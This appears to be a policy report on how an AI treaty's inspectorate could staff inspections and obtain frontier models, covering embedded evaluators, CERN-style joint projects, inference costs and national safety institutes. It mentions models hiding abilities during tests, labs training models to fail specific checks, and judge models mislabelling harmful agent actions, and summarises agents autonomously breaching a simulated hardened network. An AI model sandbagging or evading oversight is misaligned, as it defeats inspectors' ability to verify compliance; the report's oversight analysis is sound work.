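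A separate METR project comes closer than any of this to checking the running example's second rule, which limits automated AI research. For about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI's help explained much of the increase. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how large the effect was.

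The project suggests that skilled outsiders can form a view of automated research within a few months if the laboratory cooperates. Turning that view into a treaty finding would be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In the running example, Chinese officials would have to accept a contested judgement about an American company without seeing the evidence for it.

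On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will place six people in the company for four months (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will work mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

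The terms leave OpenAI a great deal of control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, decides on any request for more access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. He welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

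Access to staff may matter most to an inspectorate, because inspectors can learn from conversations what is missing from the records. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not already approved (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)).

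Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, a treaty that relies on interviews would have to protect the staff who give them.

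Embedding still has one clear advantage over secondment. Anthropic and OpenAI both admit METR's staff to sensitive parts of their work, and either company would be very unlikely to admit the other's employees on the same terms.

### Sixty secondees from five laboratories

Rivalry between laboratories could leave an inspectorate with many experts but none it can send on an inspection. If three American and two Chinese laboratories each lent the verification body 12 people for 18 months, it would have 60 secondees, and 40 would leave every year. With staggered terms, the average secondee would have been there for nine months. If security clearance and training took three months, ten of the 60 would not yet be ready to inspect.

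Recusal removes the 12 people who come from the laboratory under inspection. The host may then object to the rest, because its competitors would like to know how it trains its models. The table shows how many of the 60 remain under different rules. These counts include people still in training.

| Who may not take part | Inspection of an American laboratory | Inspection of a Chinese laboratory |
|---|---|---|
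| Nobody | 60 | 60 |
| The host's own staff | 48 | 48 |
| The host's own staff and anyone from the other country's laboratories | 24 | 12 |
| The host's own staff and anyone from a rival laboratory | 0 | 0 |

If only foreign competitors are excluded, the remaining inspectors all come from other laboratories in the host's country. For an American laboratory, they would be 24 Americans, whose own employers might prefer a lenient reading of the rules, so the other government would have little confidence in them.

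The two objections to laboratory staff, that they might leak secrets and that they might be lenient, apply to different people. The host's employees already know its secrets, so they cannot leak anything new, but the other party would not trust their judgement. A rival's employees have less reason to be lenient but could learn a great deal. An inspectorate could therefore have staff seconded from the host explain the records while others decide what the records mean. This would work only if someone else could tell when an explanation was misleading.

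Leaks would also build up over time. Each laboratory would get back eight people a year from the inspectorate, or 24 after three years, and some of them would have read its competitors' logs. Even if they disclosed nothing, they might avoid an approach they had seen fail elsewhere.

### Cooling-off periods, mixed teams and former employees

A cooling-off period after the secondment would let some secrets lose their value before secondees took them back to a competitor. If departing secondees had to wait a year, 40 people would be waiting at any time. Paying them at laboratory rates would cost another $20 million to $120 million a year. With capabilities changing every 6 to 24 months, a year might be long enough for some training methods to become common knowledge. The engineers' skills would also become outdated, so fewer people would volunteer.

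A cooling-off period before the appointment addresses bias instead. Evaluators already argue about how long it should be. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum. Its employment question covers only evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company under evaluation or a direct competitor, so it misses people who have just left a company or are about to join it. By his account, one evaluator in METR's study of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR could still correctly answer no to the question.

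Bak-Coleman cites the scientific journal PNAS as a better model, because it counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. This rule would be severe for AI inspectors, since someone away from laboratories for four years would have missed two to eight development cycles. No secondee could meet it, because secondees by definition have jobs to return to.

Mixed teams could reduce bias without excluding everyone who might be biased. An American secondee, a Chinese secondee and a permanent inspector might examine the same records, so that the others would notice if one of them ignored evidence. Each would still see the host's secrets. That exposure would be smaller if a model in a sealed machine read the logs first and the team saw only the ten entries it selected, though the team would then rely on the model to select the right ones.

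Two professional bodies for American cardiologists use a compromise between recusal and full membership. Bak-Coleman notes that they treat ties to a competing manufacturer as a conflict, and let an expert with such ties discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. A verification body could copy the ban on voting but could not safely allow the open discussion, because a secondee would learn about a competitor's logs just by hearing them discussed.

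Former employees would suit the inspectorate better than current ones. Suppose the body hires 12 people from each laboratory on five-year contracts and bars them from inspecting their old employer for the first two years. Twelve would leave each year instead of 40. About five inspectors would be barred from inspecting any one laboratory, leaving 55 available. Hosts would have less reason to reject them as rivals' staff, since no laboratory would employ them. They would have to sell any shares in AI companies, and the contract could delay their return to the industry.

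Engineers would also have to be willing to join. Matching laboratory pay for 60 people would cost $30 million to $180 million a year, which the companies would pay under secondment. The industry already plans spending on this scale. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Governments might balk at paying inspectors many times what other international civil servants earn. Some engineers would accept less for work they believed in, but a body that relied on this might struggle to recruit the specialists whom laboratories value most.

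Former employees would gradually lose touch with current practice, and a few secondees could help keep the inspectorate up to date. They could teach short courses, design tests and write artificial logs with planted violations. None of this would require seeing any laboratory's real records, so the host would have no reason to object to them. But they would learn how the inspectors look for violations and could take that knowledge back to their laboratories, so the body would have to keep its final tests and the choice of records to itself.

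## Pooling compute in a joint project modelled on CERN

States could also pool their money and computing power, train a frontier model together and let inspectors use it. The verification body would then have a model that belonged to no single company or government. Many proposed joint AI projects are named after CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva founded in 1954. Its member states combined their funds and expertise to build accelerators and detectors. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that this allowed them to do research that none could have done alone.

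CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, attributes CERN's success partly to a treaty that secures long-term funding, an entirely public budget, and freedom from control by industry or any one country, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. Each member also sends a scientific and a political delegate to CERN's governing body. A verification body would want much the same from a supplier of AI. But CERN can publish its discoveries without giving any member's rival an advantage. A joint AI project's model weights would be easy to copy and valuable to anyone who has them, so its members would have to decide who may use them.

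### What people mean by "CERN for AI"

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of the form or purpose such an organisation should have. RAND suggests comparing them using Porter's five forces, a business strategy tool that examines the power of an organisation's suppliers and customers and the pressure from rivals, newcomers and substitutes.

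The Simon Institute, a think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI", according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. They include a publicly funded counterweight to commercial laboratories, an international institute that tests models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. This account comes from a reply by the essay's author, written with the help of an AI model, so it is weaker evidence than the catalogue itself.

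Some of these institutions would not produce a model for inspectors. The European Commission's scientific advisers want a distributed institute that would give academics computing power and data, according to Science|Business. Inspectors might borrow its chips but would still need a model to run on them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a safety research centre, the AI Safety Project, that would give leading researchers computing resources and advanced models. It would presumably get the models from AI companies rather than train its own. Frazier's *Prioritizing International AI Research* also favours an international body to research AI's risks and draws lessons from CERN.

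A laboratory that trains frontier models would fill the gap. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to create one by merging existing efforts. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he argues that a single secure and transparent project would have many benefits and deserves more serious study. The merged project would start with the leading companies' models and staff, whereas a new public laboratory would have to catch up with those companies.

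### Who would hold the weights and who could use them

The most centralised design is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, proposed in 2023. States would ban the creation of AI with more than a set amount of computing power everywhere except in one international laboratory. According to a summary in *We can prevent AI disaster*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, MAGIC would share its breakthroughs only after proving them safe and would distribute the benefits to all signatories. The weights would therefore stay, at least at first, in the laboratory, which the signatories would presumably govern. Somebody would have to enforce the ban, but the arrangement does not by itself entitle inspectors to use the models.

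If MAGIC did let inspectors use its models, those models would probably be stronger than any the inspectors found in other laboratories, which would all have to stay below the limit. The inspectors would have no comparable outside model for inspecting MAGIC itself. According to the essay, the main obstacle is getting the major countries and companies to join. MAGIC would also require much more of them than the running example, in which the United States and China both continue to develop AI.

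Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes creating an inspectorate and a laboratory together. According to the Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024), his International AI Agency would monitor how countries use computing power, and only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could accumulate large numbers of chips. A "CERN for AI" would carry out frontier training runs in one facility and share the resulting models under the agency's supervision.

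This design would be the easiest to adapt for inspections. An agency that supervised a model's release would need some access to the model anyway, and the founding agreement could let the agency use it when inspecting other sites. The summary does not mention such a right, however. Supervising a release also would not by itself give the agency its own copy, so a laboratory that kept the weights on its own servers could still cut the inspectors off.

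*International Institutions for Advanced AI* comes closest to giving inspectors a claim to advanced AI. It proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership that would widen access to the technology, partly for "safety and governance objectives", which would seem to cover a verification body. The paper compares the Collaborative to the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve for countries that lose their normal supply of reactor fuel. A similar reserve of models could supply inspectors if a lender withdrew its own. But private partners would probably provide much of the technology, and they would have to accept that inspectors might use it against them.

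*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, sets out a much more detailed plan for a European institution that would also have Britain, Switzerland and Canada as founding members. The institution would at first publish its models' weights. When a model became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to qualified companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own servers and sell only their answers.

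A board with one political representative from each country would approve major decisions about developing and releasing models. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested, and the most important decisions would need a supermajority. Full members could use models from the more secure part of the institution, while partial members would have access only to less sensitive work.

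These rules cover members, licensees and customers. A verification body would be a customer unless the board gave it a separate right. To use the most capable models, it would have to send the host's records to the institution's servers. A Chinese laboratory might prefer a public European institution to an American competitor, but China would have no seat on the board that controlled those servers.

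*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a less ambitious arrangement, in which AI developers and independent evaluators would form a consortium to coordinate tests of frontier models and develop standards. Developers would keep their weights, and evaluators would study a developer's model rather than use it to inspect another company. The consortium is meant to address a shortage of independent evaluators and perverse incentives in the evaluation business, but its member developers could influence the tests their own models had to pass. The consortium would be most useful to a verification body as a source of tests for choosing which model to use in inspections.

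### A supplier that inspectors would also have to inspect

Suppose the United States, China and the eight other countries in the running example train a model for inspections. American and Chinese experts could choose the training data together, watch the training run from the beginning and look for hidden behaviour. Neither government would have to accept a finished model from the other, and inspectors could keep a copy of the weights that no single lender could take back.

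But the joint project would have to obey the agreement it was helping to enforce. Its training run would probably exceed the declaration threshold, and its researchers would want to use AI agents, which the second rule limits. If inspectors used the project's own model to examine its logs, the model might be biased in the project's favour. The inspectors might also hesitate to report a violation that could shut down their supplier.

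The parties could reduce this conflict by giving the project and the verification body separate boards, budgets and staff. Inspectors could examine the project with models borrowed from the two countries' laboratories, since those laboratories would have a commercial motive to find fault with a publicly funded competitor. A simpler option would be for the project to train a model only after companies had built comparable ones, and to have people direct its research. This would make violations less likely, but the inspectors' own model would always be somewhat behind the models they inspected.

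Voting rules could also give one country the power that a single lender would have had. Suppose the ten countries split half the votes equally and half by contribution, and the United States and China each pay 40 per cent of the cost. Each would have 25 per cent of the votes. If the other eight shared the remaining cost equally, each of them would have 6.25 per cent. If a decision needed two-thirds of the votes, either rival could block it with the help of two smaller members. If votes depended only on contributions, each rival would have 40 per cent and could block it alone. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the exact threshold to the founding members.

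Such a veto would be most damaging if the board had to approve every new model that inspectors received, because a country under investigation could block the updates. The founding agreement could instead require the project to deliver each new version automatically unless a supermajority voted against it. With a two-thirds threshold and the mixed voting system, a rival that wanted to stop a delivery without the other rival's support would need the votes of at least seven of the eight smaller members.

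Money from companies, which CERN does not accept, would create a further conflict. Petropoulos and colleagues propose an institution that would be funded mainly by governments but would also accept private investment, license its models and rent out spare chips. Some of those investors and customers could be companies that the verification body inspects. They would have no votes on the institution's main board, but the institution might be reluctant to lose their money.

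A project that includes both the United States and China would be hard to arrange, because whichever country was ahead would be teaching the other how to train better models. Even the Centre's plan would reserve full membership for trusted allies, partly to keep sensitive technology from geopolitical competitors. A European project could still supply the third model that inspectors would need to settle disagreements between an American model and a Chinese one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), an Oxford report, argues that countries it calls "bridge powers" could act as trusted brokers because of their data protection and rule of law. But that argument is about companies that want reliable AI, and Beijing might not consider a project run by American allies neutral.

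### The cost of a frontier laboratory

In *CERN for AI*, the Centre's first report on the idea, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues write that published proposals for a large European AI project range from €25 billion to €110 billion. Their own 2024 estimate is €30 billion to €35 billion over three years, and their breakdown comes to €31.5 billion. They calculated that a laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips, for its infrastructure to compete with that of the leading companies by 2026.

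| Item | Main assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at about €65,000 each | €13 billion |
| Connections between chips | Extra 28% within racks and 15% between them | €5 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt for 470 megawatts | €6.5 billion |
| Staff | 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour | €1.5 billion |
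| Other operations | Maintenance and governance | €1 billion |

The energy figure looks too high. Under the report's other assumptions (80 per cent use and 25 per cent extra power for cooling and other overheads), electricity would cost about €0.9 billion. The difference hardly affects the total, since chips, connections and buildings account for more than three-quarters of it.

Private companies were already spending far more than the €10.5 billion a year that the Centre's plan averages. Petropoulos and colleagues note that in January 2025, Microsoft's chief executive said his company would spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, roughly seven times as much. The plan aimed to match the leaders of 2026, so a project that began now would need a new estimate and probably more chips. In 2024, Juijn and colleagues cited reports that OpenAI and Microsoft planned a supercomputer with millions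 of AI chips, to open between 2028 and 2030.

Juijn and colleagues therefore advise Europe not to try to beat American companies by copying their approach. The laboratory would divide its chips among three to ten research programmes, some of which would explore neglected ways to make AI trustworthy. One could study the inner workings of models, which would help inspectors check a verification body's AI for hidden behaviour. For verification, a model that both sides could understand might be better than a more capable one that neither trusted. But they acknowledge that trustworthy AI is an unsolved scientific problem and that any ambitious attempt to solve it could fail.

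### What Europe had built and funded by late 2026

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers through a partnership called EuroHPC. In November 2026, JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, and a second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, was due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). In 2024, EuroHPC's eight machines had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most from older generations, by Juijn and colleagues' count.

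The EU's main plan for expansion is to build "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies, researchers and governments could use to train and run models. The gigafactories would not develop a shared model. On 30 July 2026, the Commission invited bids for up to seven sites, which would be funded with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion it hopes to attract from investors (The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*).

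Much of the public money is uncertain. The EU's half would be up to €500 million for each of four sites and up to €1 billion for each of three larger ones, a total of up to €5 billion. The first phase accounts for only €1 billion of this, which matches the amount already committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026). The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034. The national half is a promise to order computing time, with no fixed dates or volumes, as LeMagIT's *Infrastructure d’IA* explains. France offered to buy €100 million worth, but only from a site in France.

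Bidders have been slow to come forward. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids. The original deadline was still three weeks away, however, and bidders often wait until the last days. The deadline for the larger sites was later extended again to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare (El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Bids for the medium-sized sites are due on 4 February 2027, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*, which also lists several consortia that are preparing or considering bids.

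Some possible participants doubt that the business would be profitable. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's interviews with unnamed sources, reports that few companies want to rent chips to train their own models. The programme requires an equal split between training and inference, but the sources estimate that current demand is about 30 per cent training and 70 per cent inference. The sources may hope for better terms, but their complaint suggests that Europe could find it easier to sustain data centres for running models than for training them.

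These data centres could suit inspectors better than they would suit a frontier laboratory. A large training run needs fast connections between all its chips, so Juijn and colleagues would put theirs on at most five campuses. Yet one consortium in the gigafactory programme plans to spread its chips over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. The distance between sites would matter much less for reading logs, because a small group of chips can process each batch separately. According to science-diplomacy.eu's *How to lobby for large international science projects*, critics of a central European facility have argued in the dispute over the CERN label that AI research does not need centralised computing power. Their argument is stronger for inference than for training a frontier model.

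Under the programme, eighteen member states have also agreed to buy time at the gigafactories jointly through EuroHPC. The parties to an AI agreement could buy computing time for their inspectors in a similar way. They would still rely on American suppliers, since the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm for the hardware. The award decisions are due in the first half of 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing their contracts. Even without further delays, the first could open only in 2028 or 2029.

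### Whether the inspectorate should come first

*A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that states should begin with a treaty prohibiting the most dangerous uses and development of AI, and then create an inspectorate to enforce it. The author thinks AI safety suffers mainly from weak enforcement and a lack of political will, which a research laboratory would not remedy. The author also thinks merging the leading companies under a pause might make the world safer but is unrealistic because the companies would refuse. The author considers a new public laboratory more realistic, but expects it to stay two or three generations behind the leading companies unless they pause.

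The essay gives the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent. Governments first agreed on a general convention, and experts then helped strengthen the detailed controls over time. The EU also passed its AI Act before settling every technical threshold or creating an office to enforce the law. These examples support agreeing on rules first, but they do not show how inspectors would obtain a frontier model. An inspectorate that opened without one would have to borrow one or limit itself to simpler work such as counting chips.

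The forecast of two or three generations is also uncertain. The essay offers no calculation for it, and Petropoulos and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built competitive models with relatively few resources. But a project with ten governments on its board would probably move more slowly than a private company like DeepSeek. Even if the forecast is right, an older model might be good enough for reading logs.

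Supporters of a large European laboratory mostly make a different, commercial case. The International Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that trustworthy European models could win a market share worth trillions of euros. If that happened, inspectors could get a model from a project that governments had other reasons to fund. But the commercial case does not answer the essay's objection about enforcement, and a laboratory that depended on sales would have to choose between customers and inspectors when chips were short.

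The two sides disagree partly because they want different things from the project. Governments that mainly want to make European industry less dependent on foreign AI may accept a laboratory that takes ten years to catch up. A verification body needs a working AI system when inspections begin, so it would have to get one from another source first, even if a joint project eventually replaced that source.

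### Buying inference instead of training a model

A verification body would mostly run a model, which costs far less than training one. If the inspected laboratories used 10,000 AI agents, and each agent produced 10 million tokens of logs a day, inspectors would have 100 billion tokens to read daily. At an assumed list price of $4 per million input tokens, reading them would cost $400,000 a day, or about $146 million a year, which is roughly what 60 engineers on high laboratory salaries would cost.

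The model's answers would add to the cost. If it wrote one token for every 20 it read, and each million output tokens cost $20, the total would rise to about $183 million a year. If it reasoned at greater length and wrote one token for every five, the total would be $292 million, double the cost of input alone. Inspectors could save money by having a cheaper model read everything first. If that model's input price were a tenth of the best model's, and the best model then read only the most suspicious tenth, input would cost about $29 million a year. But violations that the cheaper model missed would not be passed to the better one.

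Three years of reading at the full input price would cost about $440 million, while the Centre's laboratory would cost roughly 70 times as much. Buying is cheaper because the verification body would share the cost of training with millions of other customers. However, it would get only the use of the model, whereas a joint project would own the weights and could produce other benefits.

Inspectors could also run a model on their own chips. Excluding research staff, the Centre's laboratory would cost about €45,000 a year per superchip, so $146 million a year would pay for roughly 3,000 superchips. To process 100 billion tokens a day, each would have to handle nearly 400 a second. Whether a superchip could reach that rate depends on the model, but even three times as many superchips would be less than 5 per cent of the Centre's cluster. States that could not jointly afford to train a frontier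 model could therefore probably afford to run one.

At these prices, permission would be harder for inspectors to get than compute. They could pay the list price for answers from the developer's servers, but a host will not want to send its logs there. To run the model in a sealed machine, inspectors would need the developer to supply the weights, the developer's government to allow their export, and the host to let the machine read its records. The first two permissions are not normally for sale, and export controls can interrupt even ordinary sales.

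Treaty parties could use their pooled money to buy a licence from a foreign developer. If the developer charged $1 billion a year for a copy of its latest model, the licence would cost less than a tenth of the annual cost of the Centre's laboratory. But a government that regards the weights as a strategic asset may refuse to release them at any price. The strongest argument for a joint project is that it would not need a foreign developer's permission to use the weights.

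The option of building their own model could also help the parties obtain one from a developer. In Porter's framework, a joint project would be a substitute, which limits the price and conditions a supplier can demand. A developer might accept stricter terms for lending its model if it expected the parties to build a public competitor otherwise. For the threat to be credible, the parties would need chips, staff and guaranteed funding. They could assemble these gradually, starting with a data centre that runs borrowed models or models with public weights, and add training capacity if developers began refusing to lend.

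## Relying on national safety institutes

A verification body without its own frontier model could ask a national institute to do its analysis. These institutes already have expert staff and regular contact with the laboratories, so they could help long before a joint project had finished training a model. But most depend on companies that can stop supplying them with models. In 2026 the US government interrupted the supply to Britain, one of its closest allies.

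### Access by voluntary agreement

Britain has no major AI developer, so its AI Security Institute (AISI) tests foreign companies' models. The companies give it access before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The American institute also started with voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda that gave it access to their models before and after release, but the memoranda had no legal force, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access under European law.

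These arrangements allow an institute to examine a company's model, but they do not appear to let it use that model to examine other companies. In the running example, AISI could test whether a declared American model can do AI research by itself. To run the same model over a Chinese laboratory's logs, its analysts would need the developer's permission or an ordinary customer account, and using the account would send the logs to the developer's servers. The verification body would gain the institute's staff, tests and findings, but not necessarily a model for reading records.

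### A British test of two OpenAI models

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers can stage attacks safely. It represents a company that does commercially sensitive research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

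The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection on individual computers, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for models to find, unlike an easier range that AISI used in April.

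Each run began with an AI agent on an attacker's computer that could reach the network but had no passwords. AISI gave the agent one objective, to recover the hash of the research administrator's password and so gain control of the research computers. The agent had no internet access or human help, and had to form hypotheses about the defences, test them and build its own tools.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
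|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. A model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 runs probably does not fail often, but its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

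The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it worked poorly in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A mistake in a router's settings also let the agents reach internal servers that AISI had meant to protect. AISI's review had missed the mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI still treats the results as a minimum, because better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them.

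This kind of test suits a verification body because the agent either has the right hash or does not, so nobody has to judge the answer. It is also cheap to repeat, since twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost would use about $2,000 worth of tokens. To check a model's research ability, inspectors could give it a problem with a measurable answer, such as training a small model to a target score with less computation than usual. Success would show that the declared model can do some AI research alone, but inspectors would have to learn from the logs whether the laboratory lets it do so.

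They would learn much less from a failure, because a model may fail for lack of time or tools, or because it is hiding its ability. Tests also go out of date quickly. Diario TI reports that AISI had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, yet the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

In a treaty dispute, the host's government would probably use a mistake like the one in the router to reject the whole result. Inspectors could prevent this by letting the host examine the test environment in advance. But the laboratory could then train its model to fail that particular test.

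### The international network of institutes

A network of institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member.

At a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its mandate also changed to centre on the science of testing, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Britain became the coordinator, as reported in Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance for independent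 evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's abilities and make results comparable. A verification body could adopt much of this guidance, but the network has no mandate to check compliance with agreements.

Its members have also tested models together. They held joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, and published the results of a third on 17 July 2025 at a meeting in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Every member except the United States appears in the list of participants, although one part of the exercise used the American institute's version of a hacking test. The main aim was to learn how to test AI agents, so the participants did not name the models they tested.

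### The third exercise: leaks and fraud

The full results are in a report by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. In the part that Singapore led, two models acted as agents, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search.

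Some tasks were requests for help with fraud, which the agent passed by refusing. Others were harmless requests that contained a trap, such as posting a list of messages from a file when one of them included a password. Model A passed an average of 46 per cent of the tasks and Model B 23 per cent.

Two other models judged the agents' actions, and people then judged the same records. Model C disagreed with the human verdict in about 23 per cent of cases and Model D in about 28 per cent. When they disagreed, the models were usually too lenient. For instance, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Sometimes a judging model recognised that an agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded that the agent had refused outright.

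A verification body that used AI to read agents' transcripts would be giving it a similar job. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than those of 2025. But both models tested were stricter than the human judges in Mandarin Chinese, though more lenient in most other languages. In the running example, a Chinese laboratory would have good reason to object to an inspector's model that was harsher on Chinese records. The result does not prove that the models were biased, because different institutes supplied the human judges for different languages, and the Mandarin judges may have been more lenient than the others.

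### The third exercise: how far method changed the results

AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran a separate set of hacking tests on two open models, labelled E and F. They used 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench benchmark and 79 mostly easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. The agents had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The institutes first ran the same baseline to make sure their set-ups matched, then changed one thing at a time.

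| What the institutes changed | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| The benchmark | The largest effect, with Cybench much harder for both models |
| The randomness of the model's output | High settings reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F's |
| The token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| The wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| The removal of one tool | No significant effect overall, because the agents usually found another way |

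Most of these changes had a limited effect, which surprised the researchers because earlier exercises had found that small changes in method could alter results a great deal. But the study covered few models and variations, and stronger models might respond differently. The changes also affected how much work the agents did. Model F used 120 times as many tokens on Intercode when the institutes removed a tool for running Python programs. An institute with a tight budget could therefore get a different result from an equally capable model.

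Repeated attempts at the same task often gave different results as well. Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model E did so for 39. The results for leaks and fraud came from a single run of each task, so small differences between languages are hard to interpret.

Chance alone could easily cause a dispute between two governments. Suppose two institutes each test the same model once on the same 156 tasks. If half the tasks always have the same outcome and the model has a 50% chance of passing each of the others, the two scores would have to differ by about 8 percentage points to be good evidence that the institutes had tested differently. If each institute ran all the tasks ten times, a gap of about 2.5 points would be enough.

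Even friendly institutes can make mistakes in reporting their results. AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, says Model F did worse at high randomness settings. The full report names Model E and supports this with charts and a technical explanation, so the summary is probably wrong. The discrepancy did no harm here, but between rivals it could look like an attempt to mislead, and both sides would need the raw records to settle the question.

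The network does not appear to have published a fourth exercise. AISI's account of its 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions plans for further guidance on agents, but no new joint test.

### The interruption of Britain's access in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended under US export controls in June 2026. Bloomberg later reported, in a story carried by Business Standard, that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to "any foreign national". A rule based on nationality would exclude most of an international inspectorate's staff, even those working in the United States.

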